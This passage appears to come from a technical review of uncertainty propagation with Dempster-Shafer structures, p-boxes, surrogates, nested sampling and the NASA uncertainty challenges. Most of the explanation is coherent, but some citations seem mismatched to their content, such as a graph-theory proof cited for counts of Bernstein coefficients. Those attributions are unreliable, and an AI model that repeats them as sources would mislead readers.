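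They also tried p-boxes with smooth bounds. In one run with 200 samples for the second fit, the error was 0.6 per cent of the variance for the largest output but 34 per cent for the smallest, which has a flat region with steep sides. The resulting p-box was still close to the reference solution, because errors at individual points partly cancel in a cumulative function. This result is encouraging for estimating overall probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy for any single interval.

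In *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Aleatory Sensitivities Across Epistemic Space*, Zhong, Tan and Fu (2026) treat the choice of polynomial terms as uncertain too. Their algorithm repeatedly adds, removes or changes terms at random, favouring combinations that fit the data without becoming too complex. The result is a range of plausible polynomials, which shows how uncertain the fit is. This range depends on a statistical model of the errors, and the original model isn't guaranteed to stay within it.

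A sparse expansion can have a large Bernstein form. As *A Proof of Albertson's Conjecture* explains, the number of Bernstein coefficients is the product of (highest degree + 1) over all the variables. Degrees of 5, 4 and 4 give 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 coefficients. Ten variables of degree 5 give about 60 million, even if the expansion has only a few dozen terms. Crespo and colleagues therefore limit their approach to a moderate number of uncertain parameters. With more parameters, the analyst can run an ordinary optimiser on the polynomial, which takes little computation but gives bounds that aren't guaranteed even for the polynomial.

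## Expensive models with many parameters

A fitted polynomial makes it quick to bound the model's output on each box, but with many parameters there are too many boxes. Fifteen parameters with ten intervals each make 10¹⁵ boxes, which would take a computer 32 years at a microsecond per box. A fire-safety study by Helton and colleagues has 16 parameters with 13 intervals each, which makes about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ boxes and would take 21,000 years at the same speed.

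Analysts can bound the model's output over only a random sample of the boxes, or simplify the structure to leave fewer boxes. If the model is slow to run, they usually also need a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of model runs.

### Drawing boxes at random

For each parameter, the computer draws one interval with probability equal to the interval's mass. Together, the intervals form a box. If the parameters are independent, the probability of drawing a given box is the product of its intervals' masses. The analyst finds the smallest and largest outputs over each box drawn and compares them with the limit. After many draws, the share of boxes whose outputs all exceed the limit estimates the belief that the output exceeds it, and the share with at least one output above the limit estimates the plausibility.

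The plausibility in the test problem is 0.18. With 1,000 draws, the estimate has a standard error of

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula, so the error would be the same with 10¹⁵ boxes as with 18. Small plausibilities take more draws to estimate, as small probabilities do in ordinary Monte Carlo simulation. If none of 1,000 boxes reaches the limit, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident only that the plausibility is below 0.003.

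Each draw takes more model runs than in ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, because it needs the minimum and maximum of y over a box instead of its value at a single point. If y only rises or only falls with each parameter, two runs per box are enough, so 1,000 draws take 2,000 runs. If an optimiser needs 100 runs per box, the same 1,000 draws take 100,000 runs. An optimiser that misses the largest output in some boxes also makes the plausibility too low, and drawing more boxes doesn't correct that.

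The method needs a definite mass for every box. Product masses or a copula provide one, but if the dependence between the parameters is unknown, there is no single set of masses to draw from.

### Estimates from existing runs

*Convergence Properties of an Interval Probabilistic Approach to System Reliability Estimation* (Joslyn and Kreinovich, 2004) shows how to estimate belief and plausibility when the analyst can't choose where to run the model and has only a file of earlier runs. The estimated belief that the system is safe is the total mass of the boxes that contain no unsafe run, and the estimated plausibility is the total mass of the boxes that contain at least one safe run. With no runs, the belief estimate is 1 and the plausibility estimate is 0. As runs accumulate, the first can only fall and the second can only rise.

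They prove that the belief reaches its exact value after a finite number of runs if the model is continuous and the runs eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible input. Suppose "safe" means that y is at most 1.7. If a box contains an unsafe point, continuity makes all points close enough to it unsafe too. Eventually a run lands on one of these points, and the box no longer counts towards the belief. Since there are finitely many boxes, every box with an unsafe point has been excluded after a finite number of runs. The plausibility of failure is one minus the belief in safety, so it becomes exact too.

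The estimated plausibility of safety may never converge to the true value. Joslyn and Kreinovich give the example y = x, with x in [0, 1] and y required to be at least 1. Only x = 1 satisfies this, so the true plausibility is 1, but random runs practically never hit that exact value and the estimate stays at 0. They therefore relax the requirement by a small margin. With enough runs, the estimate then lies between the true plausibility of the original requirement and that of the relaxed one. For an upper limit on y, the problem arises only if the smallest output in some box equals the limit exactly.

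Continuity is essential. If the output jumps at a single point that no run hits, no method can detect the jump from the runs.

The theorem doesn't give the number of runs needed, which can be large. In the test problem, the box with a in [0.5, 1] and b in [0.6, 0.8] has a mass of 0.12, but y exceeds 1.7 only in a corner that makes up 2.6 per cent of the box. A hundred random runs inside the box all miss that corner about 7 per cent of the time, and the estimated plausibility of failure is then at most 0.06 instead of 0.18.

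With many parameters, the estimate becomes useless. Joslyn and Kreinovich consider a nuclear facility with 100 parameters and two intervals for each, which gives about 10³⁰ boxes. They suggest drawing boxes at random by mass and checking only those against the runs. But if the two intervals for each parameter don't overlap and have equal masses, each run lies in only one box, so a million runs leave almost every box empty. Every empty box counts towards the belief that the system is safe, so the estimate would be almost exactly 1 even if all million runs had ended in failure.

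### Cauchy deviates

Some models have so many parameters that bounding even one box is expensive. If the model is nearly linear over the box, the output interval extends equally far on both sides of the output at the box's centre. Its half-width is

Δ = |c₁|Δ₁ + |c₂|Δ₂ + … + |cₙ|Δₙ,

where Δᵢ is the half-width of the interval for parameter i and cᵢ is the slope of the model in that parameter. Changing one parameter at a time gives all the slopes in n + 1 runs, according to Pownuk, Kosheleva and Kreinovich (2016), in *Limitations of Realistic Monte-Carlo Techniques*.

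The Cauchy-deviate method, which Kreinovich, Beck and colleagues describe in *Monte-Carlo-Type Techniques for Processing Interval Uncertainty, and Their Engineering Applications*, needs about 200 runs however many parameters there are. It relies on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails and the density

Δ / (π(x² + Δ²)).

If independent numbers follow Cauchy distributions with widths Δ₁, …, Δₙ, then their sum weighted by c₁, …, cₙ also follows a Cauchy distribution, and its width is the Δ that the analyst wants.

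The computer therefore draws a deviation from the centre for each parameter,

δᵢ = Δᵢ × tan(π(r − 0.5)),

with r uniform between 0 and 1. It runs the model with these deviations and records how far the output moves from its central value. After N runs with output changes d₁, …, d_N, the estimate of Δ is the solution of

1/(1 + (d₁/Δ)²) + … + 1/(1 + (d_N/Δ)²) = N/2.

Half of the draws for each parameter fall outside its interval. To keep all the parameters within their intervals, the computer can shrink all the deviations by a common factor and then scale the change in the output back up by the same factor. If the model is linear, this doesn't change the result.

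The distribution is used only to add up the slopes and doesn't describe the parameters. The estimate has a standard error of Δ√(2/N), so with 200 runs the analyst can be about 95 per cent confident that the true half-width is at most 1.2 times the estimate. With 50 runs the factor is 1.4, with 10 runs 2.1, and with five runs 5. The method therefore saves runs only if there are hundreds of parameters, as in ultrasonic testing, where the inputs are signal values at thousands of moments. For the 16 parameters of the fire study, finding the slopes takes only 17 runs.

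The method works only if the model is nearly linear. It failed on x³ + y + z, the example from pyuncertainnumber, even with 40,000 samples. More samples cannot correct the error, because the method always centres its interval on the central output, which is 44.5 here, while the exact range is centred on 80.5.

Kreinovich and colleagues suggest cutting the box into pieces on which the model is nearly linear. They also offer a version for quadratic models that only rise or only fall with each parameter. It nests one round of Cauchy draws inside another, so with 200 draws in each round it needs about 80,000 runs. But for such a model with n parameters, n + 3 runs are enough to find the direction of each effect and evaluate the two extreme corners. The nested version is therefore worthwhile only with tens of thousands of parameters.

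They also sketch an extension to Dempster-Shafer structures. Each box has an output interval with a midpoint and a half-width. If the model is nearly linear and many parameters have a similar influence, the midpoint and half-width are both sums of many small independent contributions, so they are approximately normally distributed. Two means, two standard deviations and a covariance then describe the whole output structure.

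Suppose a model adds 100 parameters, each with the structure {([0, 1], 0.5), ([1, 3], 0.5)}. Across the 2¹⁰⁰ boxes, the largest output in each box has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. The normal approximation gives a plausibility of 0.023 that the sum exceeds 220, while the exact value is 0.018. The relative error grows further out in the tails. The extension also doesn't suit models in which a few parameters dominate, such as the one in the fire study.

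### The fire-safety study

Helton and colleagues studied a system with two strong links, which allow it to operate only under intended conditions, and two weak links, which should fail in an accident and make it inoperable. In a fire all four links heat up, and if both strong links fail before either weak link does, a signal could set off the system. The main output, pF, is the probability that the links fail in this order in a given fire. It is a probability because links vary in manufacture and fail at slightly different temperatures.

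The 16 uncertain parameters include the temperature before the fire (−30 to 40 °C), the eventual rise in temperature (800 to 1,000 °C), and the mean temperatures at which weak links (285 to 315 °C) and strong links (560 to 580 °C) fail. Others describe how fast each link heats up. Each parameter has the 13-interval structure averaged from four experts, and Helton and colleagues treat the parameters as independent. They use simple formulas that imitate real fire simulations, which made it practical to compare the surrogate with the model.

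The analysis began with 200 model runs, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. Under the sampling distribution, an interval is chosen with probability equal to its mass, and a value is then chosen uniformly within it. The uniform distribution is used only to decide where to run the model and is not an assumption about the parameter.

A regression on the 200 runs then ranked the parameters. The heating factor of strong link 1 alone explained 47 per cent of the variance in the ranks of pF. Adding the eventual temperature rise brought this to 62 per cent, and adding the starting temperature brought it to 70 per cent.

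Helton and colleagues next fitted surrogates to the logarithm of pF with six regression methods. In the table, R² is the share of the variance that the fit explains. The last column gives the typical factor by which each surrogate's predicted pF is wrong, calculated from its prediction errors summed over the 200 runs.

| Method | Parameters in the fit | R² | Typical error in pF |
|---|---|---|---|
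| Linear regression | 12 | 0.957 | Factor of 1.7 |
| Quadratic regression | 12 | 0.997 | Factor of 1.3 |
| Locally weighted regression | 5 | 0.804 | Factor of 3.1 |
| Generalised additive model | 12 | 0.968 | Factor of 1.7 |
| Projection pursuit | 6 | 0.928 | Factor of 3.6 |
| Adaptive splines (MARS) | 13 | 0.998 | Factor of 1.4 |

Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) divide the parameter space into regions and fit a separate regression in each. Helton and colleagues chose MARS because it did at least as well as the other methods, although quadratic regression had a slightly smaller prediction error for pF. The link temperatures were much easier to fit. Three parameters were enough to predict the temperature of weak link 1 after 75 minutes with an R² of 1.0000.

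They then evaluated the surrogate at a million random points. For each box, they took the smallest and largest values among the points inside it as the output range.

To limit the number of boxes, they introduced the full structures one parameter at a time. At first, only the most important parameter had its 13 intervals, and every other parameter had a single interval covering its whole range. Adding the second parameter's intervals raised the number of boxes to 169, and adding the third's raised it to 2,197. They planned to continue until the belief and plausibility curves stopped changing.

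The test problem shows how this works:

| Parameters with their full structure | Boxes | Plausibility of y > 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| a | 3 | 0.9 |
| b | 6 | 0.367 |
| a and b | 18 | 0.18 |

For the temperature of weak link 1 after 75 minutes, three parameters were enough to complete the calculation, and the surrogate's curves were nearly identical to the model's. For pF, the curves were still changing at five parameters, which produced 371,293 boxes. A MARS fit with those five parameters has an R² of only 0.83. A sixth parameter would produce 4.8 million boxes, more than the number of sample points, and nine parameters would produce over ten billion.

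Helton and colleagues therefore replaced each 13-interval structure with five intervals, each with a mass of 0.2:

[0, 0.4], [0, 0.6], [0.2, 0.8], [0.4, 1], [0.6, 1].

The eight parameters then gave 390,625 boxes. The final bounds on pF were narrower than before, even though each parameter was described more coarsely, because three more parameters were no longer treated as plain intervals. The belief curves were so low that they were also plotted on a logarithmic scale. The results were cut off at 10⁻⁹ because the smallest pF in the 200 runs was about 10⁻⁹·⁶, and much lower values would have been extrapolation.

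A heating constant for weak link 2 unexpectedly shifted the plausibility curve much more than its contribution of 0.06 to R² would suggest, because plausibility depends on the largest output in each box, whereas R² depends on typical outputs. The order in which parameters are added also matters. In the test problem, an analyst who starts with parameter *a* sees the plausibility fall only from 1 to 0.9 and may conclude that little more will change. Adding parameter *b* then lowers it to 0.18.

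### Errors that widen and errors that narrow the bounds

Helton and colleagues state that their procedure "always bounds" the true curves. They later add that the surrogate must be a good approximation and the sample must be large enough for the estimates to converge.

The argument is correct for the plain intervals, because replacing a parameter's structure with a single interval over its whole range merges several boxes into one that contains them all. The output range of the merged box contains the output ranges of the original boxes, so the belief cannot increase and the plausibility cannot decrease.

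Sampling, by contrast, can underestimate the maximum output, since no sampled output can exceed it. About 4,500 of the million points fall inside the box in which each of the five leading parameters lies in [0.4, 0.6] on its own scale. If the output is largest at one corner of this box, the chance that any point lies in the tenth of each interval nearest that corner is only about 4 per cent. The shortfall can be large with more parameters. For a sum of ten numbers between 0 and 1, the maximum is 10, but a million uniform random points produce no value above 9 three times out of four.

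As more parameters receive their full structures, the boxes shrink and the widening disappears, but each box contains fewer sample points. A curve that keeps moving inwards may therefore be approaching the true curve or moving past it.

Another problem is that the output of a surrogate with five inputs doesn't depend on the other eleven parameters, so assigning plain intervals to those eleven has no effect. The guarantee then covers only the five parameters in the surrogate. For everything else, it relies on the condition that the surrogate is "good", which an R² of 0.83 doesn't meet.

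The five-interval simplification isn't safe either. Helton and colleagues call it conservative, but it gives a plausibility of 0.4 that a parameter lies in the lowest tenth of its range, while the original structure gives 0.46. Rounding outward, as when cutting a p-box into slices, would have produced

[0, 0.6], [0, 0.7], [0.1, 0.9], [0.3, 1], [0.4, 1].

These intervals guarantee valid bounds on the probability of passing a limit if the output only rises or only falls with each parameter, but they are much wider, with an average width of 0.68 compared with 0.51 in the original structure.

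The claim that the procedure always bounds the truth is therefore too strong. The 200 runs were still worthwhile, because one set of runs served every output and showed which parameters mattered. With a fast surrogate, however, an analyst can keep all 16 structures in full, sample boxes with probability proportional to their mass, and run an optimiser on the surrogate in each box. Ten thousand boxes give a standard error of 0.004 for a plausibility of 0.18. The accuracy then depends mainly on the surrogate and the optimiser, and the analyst can test the surrogate by running the model at the extreme points the optimiser finds.

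### Software and newer surrogates

Sandia's package Dakota, which reached version 6.24 in May 2026, still includes evidence theory. Its local methods use gradients to find the smallest and largest outputs in each box, which works well if the model has no separate peaks or valleys there. Dakota's *global_evidence* manual page lists four alternatives:

| Option | How it finds the extremes in a box |
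|---|---|
| lhs | Takes the smallest and largest values in a Latin hypercube sample |
| sbgo | Optimises a fixed Gaussian-process surrogate |
| ego | Optimises a Gaussian-process surrogate and improves it with new runs |
| ea | Runs an evolutionary algorithm in every box |

The sampling option uses 10,000 points by default, and the manual recommends at least that many, but this can be far too few. If each of ten parameters has three equally wide, non-overlapping intervals, 10,000 evenly spread points leave about 84 per cent of the boxes empty. For models that are slow to run, the manual recommends using a surrogate, which makes each evaluation fast but doesn't reduce the number of boxes.

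The Python package pyuncertainnumber offers all its methods for bounding a box through a single function, so an analyst can easily switch between them and compare the results.

*Surrogate modeling for uncertainty quantification in nonlinear dynamics* (2025) lists the most common surrogates as polynomial chaos, low-rank tensor approximations, Gaussian processes, support vector machines and neural networks. A Gaussian process gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near existing runs and larger elsewhere. In adaptive sampling, this standard deviation can be used to choose where to run the model next. According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), adaptive sampling improves the surrogate while keeping the number of model runs low.

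Adaptive sampling is especially useful when the question is whether the output exceeds a single limit. Once one run in a box exceeds the limit, the box counts towards the plausibility, and the model's exact maximum in that box no longer matters. The remaining runs can go to boxes where the surrogate's prediction is close to the limit. But the surrogate's standard deviation depends on assumptions about how smooth the model is, so it doesn't guarantee a bound on the error.

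He and Hussaini found that earlier studies combining Dempster-Shafer structures with polynomial surrogates had worked well on their examples but lacked a rigorous error analysis. They measure the error of an output structure by taking the larger end-point error in each box and averaging over the boxes, weighted by mass. This measure is useful overall but can be misleading for rare failures. If a surrogate underestimates the highest temperature by 100 degrees in a box with a mass of 0.001, the measure rises by only 0.1 degrees, even if that is the only box in which the seal can melt.

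## Models that contain random variation as well

In the calculations so far, the model gives one output for each choice of parameter values, and all the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Most engineering problems also involve quantities that vary by chance, often with a distribution that is only partly known, as Li and colleagues note of wind loads on buildings.

### Two levels of uncertainty

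The analyst first sorts the inputs into two levels. The outer level contains the unknown constants e, which a Dempster-Shafer structure describes. The inner level contains the quantities that vary by chance, which have probability distributions. An unknown constant may be a parameter of one of these distributions, such as the mean strength of a type of beam.

Once e is fixed, only random variation remains, and an ordinary probability calculation gives a single number,

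p(e) = Prob(y exceeds the limit, given e).

Like any other model, p is a function of e, so the analyst can propagate the structure through it one box at a time. Each box gives an interval of probabilities, and the result is a structure on the probability of failure.

Take the earlier example of a random strength with standard deviation 10 and a random load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4. Suppose the evidence puts a mass of 0.6 on a mean strength between 48 and 52, and 0.4 on one between 45 and 55. The failure probability falls as the mean strength rises, so the ends of each interval are enough:

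{([0.0015, 0.0047], 0.6), ([0.0006, 0.0101], 0.4)}.

The belief that at most 5 in 1,000 fail is 0.6, and the plausibility is 1. The intervals contain frequencies of failure, and the masses measure the evidence about those frequencies.

An analyst interested in every possible limit can calculate a whole CDF for each e. Each box then gives a p-box, so the result is a structure whose focal elements are p-boxes. Such results are hard to draw. In *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008) study the reliability of a coastal dike, and their sample of the unknown constants produces 10,256 CDFs. They plot 50 of them and show how to summarise such a family by curves at fixed levels of belief and plausibility, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A simpler summary keeps only the lowest and highest values of all the CDFs at each point,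 which gives a single p-box but discards the masses.

### Nested sampling

If p(e) has no formula, the analyst can estimate it with two nested loops. The outer loop picks values for the unknown constants. For each choice, the inner loop draws the random quantities many times, runs the model on every draw and counts how often the output exceeds the limit. The smallest and largest estimates within a box give its interval of probabilities.

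The total number of model runs is the product of the sizes of the two loops. Estimating a probability of about 0.01 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes roughly 10,000 runs. With 18 boxes and 50 choices of e in each, the total is 9 million. The estimates are also noisy, so the largest of the 50 may be high by chance. Reusing the same random draws for every e makes the estimates easier to compare.

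Roy and Balch apply nested sampling to a supersonic nozzle that must produce a thrust of at least 2,600 newtons with 95 per cent confidence. The gas supply pressure varies from run to run, with a mean of 6 megapascals and a standard deviation of 0.075 megapascals. The effective radius of the exit is a constant between 16 and 20 millimetres, but its value is unknown because nobody knows to what extent the flow along the wall is turbulent. They evaluate the model at 100 random pressures for each of 20 radii, so the 2,000 evaluations give 20 CDFs of the thrust, one for each radius.

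Depending on the radius, the thrust that the nozzle reaches in 95 per cent of runs lies between 2,647.6 and 2,714.4 newtons. The designer has to use the lower figure. Assuming a uniform distribution for the radius gives 2,688.8 newtons, about 40 more than the designer can count on.

When only the uncertainty in the inputs is counted, the lower figure is therefore 48 newtons above the requirement. Roy and Balch also allow 36.8 newtons for numerical error, and at half the working pressure the model differs from invented test measurements by 28.8 newtons. Subtracting both amounts from the lower figure leaves 2,582 newtons, which is below the requirement.

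### Keeping the levels apart

The analyst can also swap the loops. The outer loop then draws the random quantities, and the inner loop finds the smallest and largest output over all values of the unknown constants. This gives a structure on y itself, but it lets the unknown constants take different values in each draw.

To show the difference, Roy and Balch use the function

Z = (X + Y − 1)²,

where X is random and uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is known only to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the system fails if Z exceeds 0.64, which happens when X + Y is below 0.2 or above 1.8. If Y is always 1, the system fails whenever X is above 0.8. If Y is always 0, it fails whenever X is below 0.2. Either way the probability of failure is 0.2, and no other constant makes it higher. But if Y can change with X, it can be 0 whenever X is low and 1 whenever X is high, and the probability doubles.

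| Treatment of Y | Probability that Z exceeds 0.64 |
|---|---|
| Unknown constant, in the outer loop | 0 to 0.2 |
| Free to change with X, in the inner loop | 0 to 0.4 |
| Uniform and independent of X, in a single loop | 0.04 |

The order of the loops makes no difference for the sum X + Y, because the same value of Y is worst for every X. The nozzle behaves much the same way, and the two orders gave similar p-boxes.

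Roy and Balch recommend putting the intervals in the outer loop if they describe fixed constants or quantities independent of the random ones. If nobody knows how an interval quantity depends on the random ones, as in a study they mention of models of Mars's atmosphere, the wider result is correct. The single loop is the worst choice because it puts a distribution back on a quantity known only as an interval.

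### A system driven by noise

For some models, equations for the mean and variance can replace the inner loop. Terejanu, Singla and colleagues (2011), in *Approximate Propagation of both Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainty through Dynamic Systems*, demonstrate this on

dx/dt = −a₁x + Γ(t).

The first term pulls x back towards 0 at the rate a₁. The second is white noise, a rapidly fluctuating random push. Over a short time h, it shifts x by a random amount with mean 0 and variance q₁²h, where q₁ is the strength of the noise. At the start, x is normally distributed with mean 1.1. Both a₁ and q₁ are unknown constants:

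a₁: {([0.86, 0.90], 0.2), ([0.89, 0.96], 0.8)},

q₁: {([0.2, 0.3], 0.6), ([0.3, 0.4], 0.4)}.

The question is how probable it is that x is at most −0.5 at time t = 2.

Let m₁ be the mean of x and m₂ the mean of x². Over a short time h, x changes by −a₁xh plus the noise. The noise averages to zero, so m₁ changes by −a₁m₁h. In x², the pull towards 0 contributes −2a₁x²h, and the noise adds its variance, q₁²h. Dividing by h gives the moment equations

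dm₁/dt = −a₁m₁,

dm₂/dt = −2a₁m₂ + q₁².

The variance v = m₂ − m₁² then follows dv/dt = −2a₁v + q₁², and the solutions are

m₁(t) = m₁(0) × e^(−a₁t),

v(t) = v(0) × e^(−2a₁t) + q₁²(1 − e^(−2a₁t)) / (2a₁).

The first part of the variance is left over from the initial spread, and the second part comes from the accumulated noise. Because the equation is linear and both the starting value and the noise are normal, x stays normal. Its mean and variance therefore determine its whole distribution, which can be computed without random draws.

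The paper gives 2.42 as the initial variance, but its equations use it as the initial value of m₂. The initial variance is therefore 2.42 − 1.1² = 1.21, which fits the published results.

Terejanu and colleagues bound the moments over each of the four boxes with their Bernstein method and report these focal elements at t = 2:

| a₁ | q₁ | Mass | Mean of x | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.86, 0.90] | [0.2, 0.3] | 0.12 | [0.182, 0.197] | [0.055, 0.090] |
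| [0.89, 0.96] | [0.2, 0.3] | 0.48 | [0.161, 0.186] | [0.047, 0.084] |
| [0.86, 0.90] | [0.3, 0.4] | 0.08 | [0.182, 0.197] | [0.082, 0.129] |
| [0.89, 0.96] | [0.3, 0.4] | 0.32 | [0.161, 0.186] | [0.076, 0.122] |

The exact solutions agree with this table to within 0.001, apart from the lowest variance in the last row, which should be 0.072 instead of 0.076.

### From mean and variance to a probability

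To turn a row into a range of probabilities, Terejanu and colleagues take the lowest and highest normal CDF whose mean and variance lie in the two intervals. A lower mean makes x ≤ −0.5 more probable. So does a larger variance, because −0.5 is below the mean. The upper bound therefore combines the lowest mean with the largest variance, and the lower bound combines the highest mean with the smallest variance. (The paper prints the labels of these two envelopes the wrong way round.) For the first row,

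upper bound = Φ((−0.5 − 0.182) / √0.090) ≈ 0.0115,

lower bound = Φ((−0.5 − 0.197) / √0.055) ≈ 0.0015.

This range is wider than necessary. The lowest mean occurs at a₁ = 0.90 and the largest variance at a₁ = 0.86, so no single value of a₁ produces both. Treating the mean and variance as separate intervals ignores the fact that both depend on a₁, much as interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same variable in a formula as if they could vary separately.

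The remedy is to treat the probability itself as the output and bound it directly over a₁ and q₁. In these boxes it rises with q₁ and falls with a₁, so two corners of each box are enough:

| Mass | Probability from separate intervals | Probability bounded directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.15% to 1.15% | 0.18% to 0.99% |
| 0.48 | 0.08% to 1.13% | 0.11% to 0.89% |
| 0.08 | 0.75% to 2.88% | 0.85% to 2.61% |
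| 0.32 | 0.64% to 2.92% | 0.68% to 2.47% |

The difference can affect a decision. If a regulation requires the probability to be at most 1 per cent, the first two rows meet the requirement with the direct bounds, so the belief in compliance is 0.6. No row meets it with the separate intervals, and the belief is 0.

The initial variance matters even more. With 2.42 instead of 1.21, the range in the first row would be 1.1 to 2.6 per cent.

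### Gaussian closure for nonlinear models

The two moment equations were enough because the model is linear. For

dx/dt = −x³ + Γ(t),

with noise of strength q, the same derivation gives

dm₁/dt = −m₃,

dm₂/dt = −2m₄ + q²,

where m₃ and m₄ are the means of x³ and x⁴. The equations for these involve m₅ and m₆, and so on without end.

Gaussian closure breaks off this chain by assuming that x is always normally distributed. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v,

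m₃ = μ³ + 3μv,

m₄ = μ⁴ + 6μ²v + 3v².

Substituting these leaves two equations for two unknowns, and the analyst can again bound the solution over each box.

The assumption can cause large errors. With q = 1, the example settles into a steady distribution with mean 0. Gaussian closure gives −6v² + 1 = 0, so v is about 0.41. The exact density is proportional to exp(−x⁴/2), which has a variance of 0.48. For x ≤ −1.5, closure gives a probability of 0.94 per cent, more than twice the exact 0.44 per cent. This error is on the cautious side, but in other cases closure could underestimate the probability. If the equation is dx/dt = x − x³ + Γ(t) and the noise is weak, x spends most of its time near −1 or near 1, so its density has two peaks, which a normal distribution cannot represent.

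Terejanu and colleagues test their method only on the linear example, for which the normal distribution is exact, so their results don't show how accurate closure is in other cases. The intervals for the unknown constants don't account for the error that closure introduces. Before relying on closure, an analyst should simulate the full model at a few values of the constants and compare the resulting probabilities with those obtained using closure.

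### The NASA Langley challenge of 2014

A much larger test came from NASA's Langley Research Center. Crespo and colleagues built the problem around a remotely piloted model aircraft with two jet engines, and supplied the simulation as a black box. The problem has 21 uncertain parameters and eight requirements, and the system fails if it violates any requirement. Four of the parameters are random with known distributions, and four are constants known only within an interval. The other 13 are random with distributions of a known type, such as the beta distribution, but the numbers that set the distribution's shape are known only within intervals.

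Each of these 13 parameters has a distributional p-box, which contains only distributions of the stated type, whereas a free p-box contains every CDF between its bounds. Crespo and colleagues warn that replacing a distributional p-box with a free one can widen the range of failure probabilities to the whole interval from 0 to 1. They also warn that a search can make the range too narrow by missing the worst case and returning, for example, half the true maximum.

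Patelli, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Uncertainty management in multidisciplinary design of critical safety systems*, tried both orders of the loops. With the unknown constants in the outer loop, they searched a space of 31 intervals at about 50,000 points and made 1,000 random draws at each, which took 50 million model runs. These runs would have taken about 120 days on an ordinary computer but took 80 hours on a cluster. With the random draws in the outer loop, they made 1,000 draws and used a genetic algorithm to find the smallest and largest output for each, which took about 5 million runs.

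They also had 50 observations of an intermediate output, which they used to narrow eight of the intervals. Only two became much narrower. Following the rules of the challenge, NASA then gave them better information about four parameters of their choice, which they picked by a sensitivity analysis. The ranges for the failure probability were:

| | Unknown constants outside | Random draws outside |
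|---|---|---|
| Before NASA's information | 0.064 to 0.82 | 0 to 1 |
| After NASA's information | 0.24 to 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.41 |

The second method gives wider ranges because it treats the distributional p-boxes as free p-boxes. It picks the worst shape of each distribution again for every random draw, although the real parameter has the same distribution in all draws.

The true range probably lies between the two results, since a search of 31 dimensions with 50,000 points is likely to miss the extremes. But with 1,000 draws, an estimated probability of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.015, so part of the gap between 0.38 and 0.41 may be noise. The extra information about four parameters narrowed the range far more than the choice of method did.

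### The 2025 challenge

The next example has fewer inputs but gives the analyst less initial information. NASA and DNV's *UQ Challenge announcement* (2024) lists two random inputs, three unknown constants, three control variables that the designer sets, and a random seed. Teams had to use data to infer the distribution of the random inputs and a set E that contains the true constants. According to Agrell and colleagues, each team could query the "real" system, itself a simulation, at ten control settings and received 100 samples for each.

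The teams then had to choose controls for several goals. One goal was to get the best performance while keeping the failure probability below 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, for every value in E. Agrell and colleagues remind participants in the official description that the unknown constants have only one value in E. These constants therefore belong in the outer loop.

Rocchetta, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Uncertainty Quantification and Optimization for solving the 2025 NASA-DNV Challenge*, compared three descriptions of the uncertainty. One was a Dempster-Shafer structure built by "data peeling". They enclosed the observed outputs in a box, removed the observations on its boundary, enclosed the rest in a smaller box, and continued inwards. A statistical result for random samples gives a lower bound on the probability that each box contains a new observation. They then ran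 the model on random inputs and noted which boxes the outputs fell into, to obtain corresponding nested sets of inputs.

The second description keeps the simulated inputs whose outputs most resemble the data and fits a smooth density to them. The third uses beta distributions with intervals for their parameters. All three greatly narrowed the ranges of the unknown constants. The resulting sets overlap, and Rocchetta and colleagues conclude that the overlap probably contains the true values.

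The three predictions agree much less well. These are the upper limits for one of the six outputs:

| Description of the uncertainty | 95% limit | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data peeling | 606 | 739 |
| Closest simulations | 836 | 1,056 |
| Beta distributions | 1,198 | 1,660 |

Data peeling may give the lowest limits partly because Rocchetta and colleagues draw their final samples from a single distribution inside the structure, and so lose some of the structure's width. Agreement about the unknown constants did not lead to agreement about extreme outputs.

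The data were also far too few to confirm the required reliability. At several control settings none of the 100 samples failed, but the upper confidence limit on the failure probability was still 3.6 per cent. A team would need about 3,000 samples without a failure at a single setting to show with 95 per cent confidence that this probability is below 1 in 1,000, and each team had 1,000 samples in total. Any claim to meet the target therefore depends on the simulation model and the fitted distributions.

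Another team, Könecke, Schneider and Hanss, used possibility theory in *Sampling-Based Possibility Theory for Engineering Analysis Under Uncertainty*. They call their results deliberately cautious and expect them to be among the more conservative responses.

### Vague descriptions

Some evidence describes a vague range rather than random variation or an interval with sharp limits. A biologist may say that the gaps between the sensory hairs on an animal's antenna are usually 5 to 15 hair widths, without ruling out wider or narrower ones. A fuzzy set represents such a statement by giving every value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. In *Quantification of various types of uncertainty in biological computational models*, Chavarri, He and colleagues (2026) give gaps of 5 to 15 a membership of 1, which falls linearly to 0 at gaps of 1 and 50. Gaps from 3 to 32.5 therefore have a membership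 of at least 0.5. Raising this threshold gives a narrower interval that lies inside the previous one.

Their framework combines such fuzzy sets with masses and random variables. A random fuzzy set is a structure whose focal elements are fuzzy sets. The belief and plausibility of an event A are

Bel(A) = the sum of mᵢ × (1 − the highest membership in focal element i of any value outside A),

Pl(A) = the sum of mᵢ × (the highest membership in focal element i of any value inside A).

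If every membership is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary definitions.

Polynomial chaos gives the average output over the random variables for each choice of the unknown constants. For each focal element, Chavarri and colleagues then find the smallest and largest average at about ten levels of membership. These nested intervals form a fuzzy set for the output, which has the same mass as the focal element it came from.

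They apply this to a model of a heart cell that receives a stimulus every 600 milliseconds. The output is how long the cell stays electrically active after each stimulus. Of the four uncertain time constants, two are random with normal distributions. One is vague, with full membership only at 0.1 milliseconds and none at 0.3. The last has masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on [100, 133], [133, 167] and [167, 200] milliseconds. The average duration has these focal elements:

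| Mass | Durations with full membership, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 334.6 to 343.5 |
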